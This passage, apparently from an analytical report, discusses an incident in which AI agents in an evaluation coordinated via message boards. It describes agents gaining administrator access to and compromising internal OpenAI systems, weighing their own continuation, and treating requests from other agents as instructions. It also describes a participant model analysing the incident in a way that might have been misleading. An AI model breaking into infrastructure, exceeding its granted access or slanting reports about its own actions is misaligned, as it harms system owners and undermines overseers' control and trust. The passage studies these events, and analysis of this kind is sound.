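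Some of the agents' behaviour did little for their own scores. They passed on discoveries that were of no use to them, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs. One had a very large budget left but believed it had already disqualified itself. It judged its prospects "maybe already near zero" and agreed to go ahead. Another agent cancelled its attempt at a kind of experiment it had devised, estimating that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry more than a 20% risk of spoiling its task.

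Den Otter thought a rational machine would put its survival first. These agents treated staying switched on as useful only while it could still earn them a score, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky would not have predicted that they would then help each other, because helping strangers was not part of the task.

That help is the incident's best candidate for a goal that nobody assigned, but it has two ordinary explanations. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have carried the habit over to a situation where nobody wanted it. They also received thousands of requests from one another and may have treated these as instructions. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The chain of adopted goals that Luck and d'Inverno described seems to have started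 here with agents trying to pass a test that people had set.

### How far the incident generalises

A single incident, however large, is an anecdote, and Summerfield and colleagues would want to know whether it would happen again. In a sense it already had. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and in late June some of them gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system and left messages there. OpenAI paused some of its tests, and on 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and within a day agents were leaving each other messages again. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's report, says OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) as of security.

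Defense One (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. If that is right, the behaviour is not a fixed drive, and developers can do a great deal to suppress it. But the figure is the company's own, and it is less reassuring when there are many agents. If 5% of agents would attack an outside system, a hundredfold drop would leave one in 2,000, or ten in a launch of 20,000. In July, a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

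It will be hard to learn more about this model, because OpenAI has deactivated it and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers can't use it either. Nobody can now run the controls that would best separate the effect of training from the effect of a broken test, such as giving the same agents solvable tasks or telling them plainly that they may report a task as impossible.

People did stop the incident, though not neatly, so it was not a loss of control in the early argument's sense. Most of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some noticed that their access no longer worked, and one concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. OpenAI says that agents compromised more of its own systems over the following days, a period METR did not investigate.

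Many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of words or more, far too much for three people to read in six days, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. The model produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR says it had to defer substantially to this analysis and could not have done a similar investigation in the time without it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that it had lied, but couldn't rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.
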